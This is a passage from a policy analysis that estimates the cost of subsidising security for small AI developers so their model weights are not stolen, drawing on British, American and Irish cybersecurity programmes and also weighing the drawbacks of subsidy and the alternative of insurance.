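| NSA services for contractors | More than 1,000 partners by May 2024 | No published total found | Counts of blocked connections |
| Irish grants for small firms | 50 firms in 2024 and 2025 | €1.74 million | No measured effect |

The British programme is the closest match, because it was open to AI companies with fewer than 50 employees. It helped them get Cyber Essentials Plus, a basic security certificate that includes an outside audit. Innovate UK Business Connect's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme* describes about 20 hours of free advice, with no money for software or hardware. At the $260 an hour that the Pentagon assumes for outside consultants, the advice is worth about $5,200 per firm. The NCSC approved 76 emerging-technology companies in the year to August 2024, but the programme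 closed to such companies in March 2025.

An organisation's confidence is a poor measure of its security. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Those that had never held it were about as confident as those that had, which the evaluators attributed to probable overconfidence.

Insurance claims are better evidence. Organisations with the certificate made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy, and the NCSC later gave a figure of 92 percent. Careful organisations are more likely to get certified, so not all of the difference is due to the certificate. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, partly avoided this problem by asking more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get the Plus certificate. Security incidents fell by about 80 percent, though nobody knows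 how many there would have been without the certificate.

The American grants averaged about $205,000 per project. GAO checked whether officials had followed the law in awarding them and asked recipients for their views, but didn't test whether the recipients had become harder to attack. Government Technology reports that officials thought the programme's four years were too short, and that most state and local governments still weren't meeting recommended security goals. Those governments might have done worse without the money.

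Public support can also stop suddenly. Federal funding for another set of services for state and local governments ended in 2025. The Center for Internet Security's *2025 Year in Review* says the non-profit then paid more than $1 million a month to keep them running for over 19,000 organisations. That is about $53 per organisation per month, so a shared service can be cheap. A start-up that had used a grant to hire two security employees would need far more than that each month to keep them if the grant ended.

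Free services don't always attract users. David McKeown, a senior Pentagon technology official, said in Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022) that only about 1 percent of defence contractors were using the Pentagon's free help that year. He thought companies feared that officials would find an "abysmal" network and that the news would leak. Effort is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since one small manufacturer told the NSA (2024) that setting up the filter took 15 minutes. The filter had blocked billions of malicious queries by 2024, but that doesn't show how many break-ins it prevented.

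Ireland went furthest in paying for security fixes. A firm first got a €3,000 review, then applied for a grant covering 80 percent of the cost of the recommended fixes. The average grant was about €35,000, and recipients included kitchen makers and a cheese company. NCSC Ireland's *NCSC NCC-IE Cyber Security Improvement Grant* (2026) concludes that all 50 firms became more secure, but it has no before-and-after measurements to support this.

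Ireland turned down 66 of 116 applications, so the rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group. A programme for AI developers could choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery and run the same automated attack on winners and losers a year later. At $168 each, the computing for 116 tests would cost less than $20,000.

None of these schemes shows whether public money can get a small organisation to SL3. The British certificate covers common attacks from the internet, which puts it closer to SL1.

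### A bill for 100 developers

At the Department of Defense's prices for Level 3 engineering, the one-off work and three years of running costs for 100 developers come to

100 × ($2.7 million + 3 × $0.49 million) = $417 million

Keeping the protection running would cost $49 million a year, assuming every developer already has the 110 basic controls. Installing and certifying everything would raise the cost to about $467 million.

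The table compares this with other versions of the subsidy. It assumes that five of the 100 developers have a dangerous model, which is a guess.

| Who qualifies | What the government pays for | Three-year bill |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | CMMC Level 3 engineering | $417 million |
| All 100 | 80 percent of the same costs | $334 million |
| All 100 | SL3, worked budget for a 30-person start-up | $235 million to $1.1 billion |
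| Five with dangerous models | CMMC Level 3 engineering | $21 million |
| Five with dangerous models | Priced parts of SL4 | $115 million to $130 million |

Paying to protect only dangerous models cuts the government's bill by 95 percent if those models get the same protection as others, but they need more. Protecting them at SL4 reduces the saving to about 70 percent, not counting the cost of the special hardware.

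The smaller programme is also much easier to justify. In the earlier example of a virus model, a theft did $1 billion of expected harm. Spending $26 million to guard such a model for three years is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 2.6 percentage points. If the $4.17 million for an ordinary developer lowers the chance by 10 points, a theft would have to do about $42 million of damage to justify the expense, and most small developers' models aren't worth nearly that much.

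### What could go wrong

Some of the money would pay for security that developers would have bought anyway. Cyber Essentials users told DSIT's evaluators that they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate. The NCSC found that about 40 percent of smaller certified organisations were using the controls for the first time, so the rest presumably had them already. If the same were true of the 100 developers, the $417 million would buy new protection for only 40 of them, at $10.4 million each.

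That probably overstates the waste, because few start-ups would buy SL3 with their own money. A subsidy can also bring spending forward. One participant in the British programme told IASME, the company that runs it, that better security had been on its "wish list" for years.

Asking developers to pay a share would discourage those who don't need the protection. Under Ireland's 80 percent rule, each would contribute $834,000 over three years, or $278,000 a year. That is 3.5 percent of the 30-person start-up's budget but nearly 19 percent of the university lab's, so the rule could exclude the lab with the virus model.

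A more serious worry is that the subsidy would help people build models that nobody should build. The cost of guarding a virus model may be all that stops a lab from training one, and a government subsidy for SL4 would remove that obstacle. The government could limit the damage by paying only after independent reviewers agreed that the research was worth the risk, and by offering to pay for moving or deleting existing models. Nevo's research proposals mostly avoid the problem because they would produce tools for later use without funding any particular model.

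Government funding for protection would at least let a small team test its model thoroughly without fearing the cost of securing it. But some teams would exaggerate the danger to get the money, so the government would have to run the tests itself or choose who runs them.

Grants could also raise the cost of hiring scarce security specialists. If 100 developers each hired two to five security staff, they would need 200 to 500 people at once, many of whom already have security jobs elsewhere. CMMC had a similar shortage, with only 633 certified assessors in late 2025, according to CSIS. Free services use specialists better because one team can serve many developers.

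Accepting help may mean giving the government access to internal information. The NSA analyses records of the internet addresses that its users' computers look up. An agency official told ClearanceJobs that the arrangement is voluntary and that the NSA signs a non-disclosure agreement with each partner. Reports from the British security reviews go to selected staff at several public bodies, including part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. The Cipher Brief article argues that the US government should understand even the models that companies never plan to release.

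Such access would deter many labs, especially those with foreign staff or partners. A voucher for a private tester who reports only to the developer would reassure them, but the government would find it harder to tell whether its money had helped.

Most schemes also favour domestic firms. Ireland required Irish or EU ownership, and Britain requires UK registration. This makes political sense, but a dangerous model stolen from a Canadian lab threatens Americans as much as one stolen from a Boston lab. To limit distortion of competition, Britain excludes companies that have received more than £315,000 of certain kinds of subsidy within three years. Even the cheap version of SL3 costs $2.3 million over three years, so a government would need a different legal route to pay for it.

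### Could insurers do it instead?

Insurers could give developers a reason to buy security, without public money, by charging careful developers less. Suppose a policy covers the full $50 million that a start-up would lose if someone stole its weights, and SL3 lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 4 percent. Expected claims fall from $5 million to $2 million a year, so the insurer could cut the premium by up to $3 million. That is far more than the extra $529,000 a year that the cheap version of SL3 costs compared with SL2. If the policy covers only $1 million, the insurer could cut the premium by at most $60,000, and the start-up would save money by staying at SL2.

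Real policies are closer to the second case. Cyber insurance typically pays for investigating a breach, lost business and customers' claims, but often excludes the value of stolen trade secrets. Insurers would struggle to price cover for weights, because there are no confirmed thefts to learn from and start-ups can't claim for thefts they don't notice. They would also worry that a flaw in one popular chip or library could expose dozens of clients in the same week.

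IAPS expects a security standard for AI data centres to help companies show insurers how well they protect themselves. Insurers could then more easily tell careful developers from careless ones, but they couldn't use the standard to work out how often thefts happen or what they cost.

Insurance works even less well for harm to the public. A liability policy pays only what the developer legally owes, and investigators might never trace an outbreak to a stolen model. If a law made the developer fully liable and required it to buy insurance, the premium for the virus model would have to be at least $100 million a year, assuming a 10 percent yearly chance of theft and the same $1 billion of expected harm per theft. That is far more than the university lab could pay, and no insurer could cover an outbreak that cost $1 trillion.
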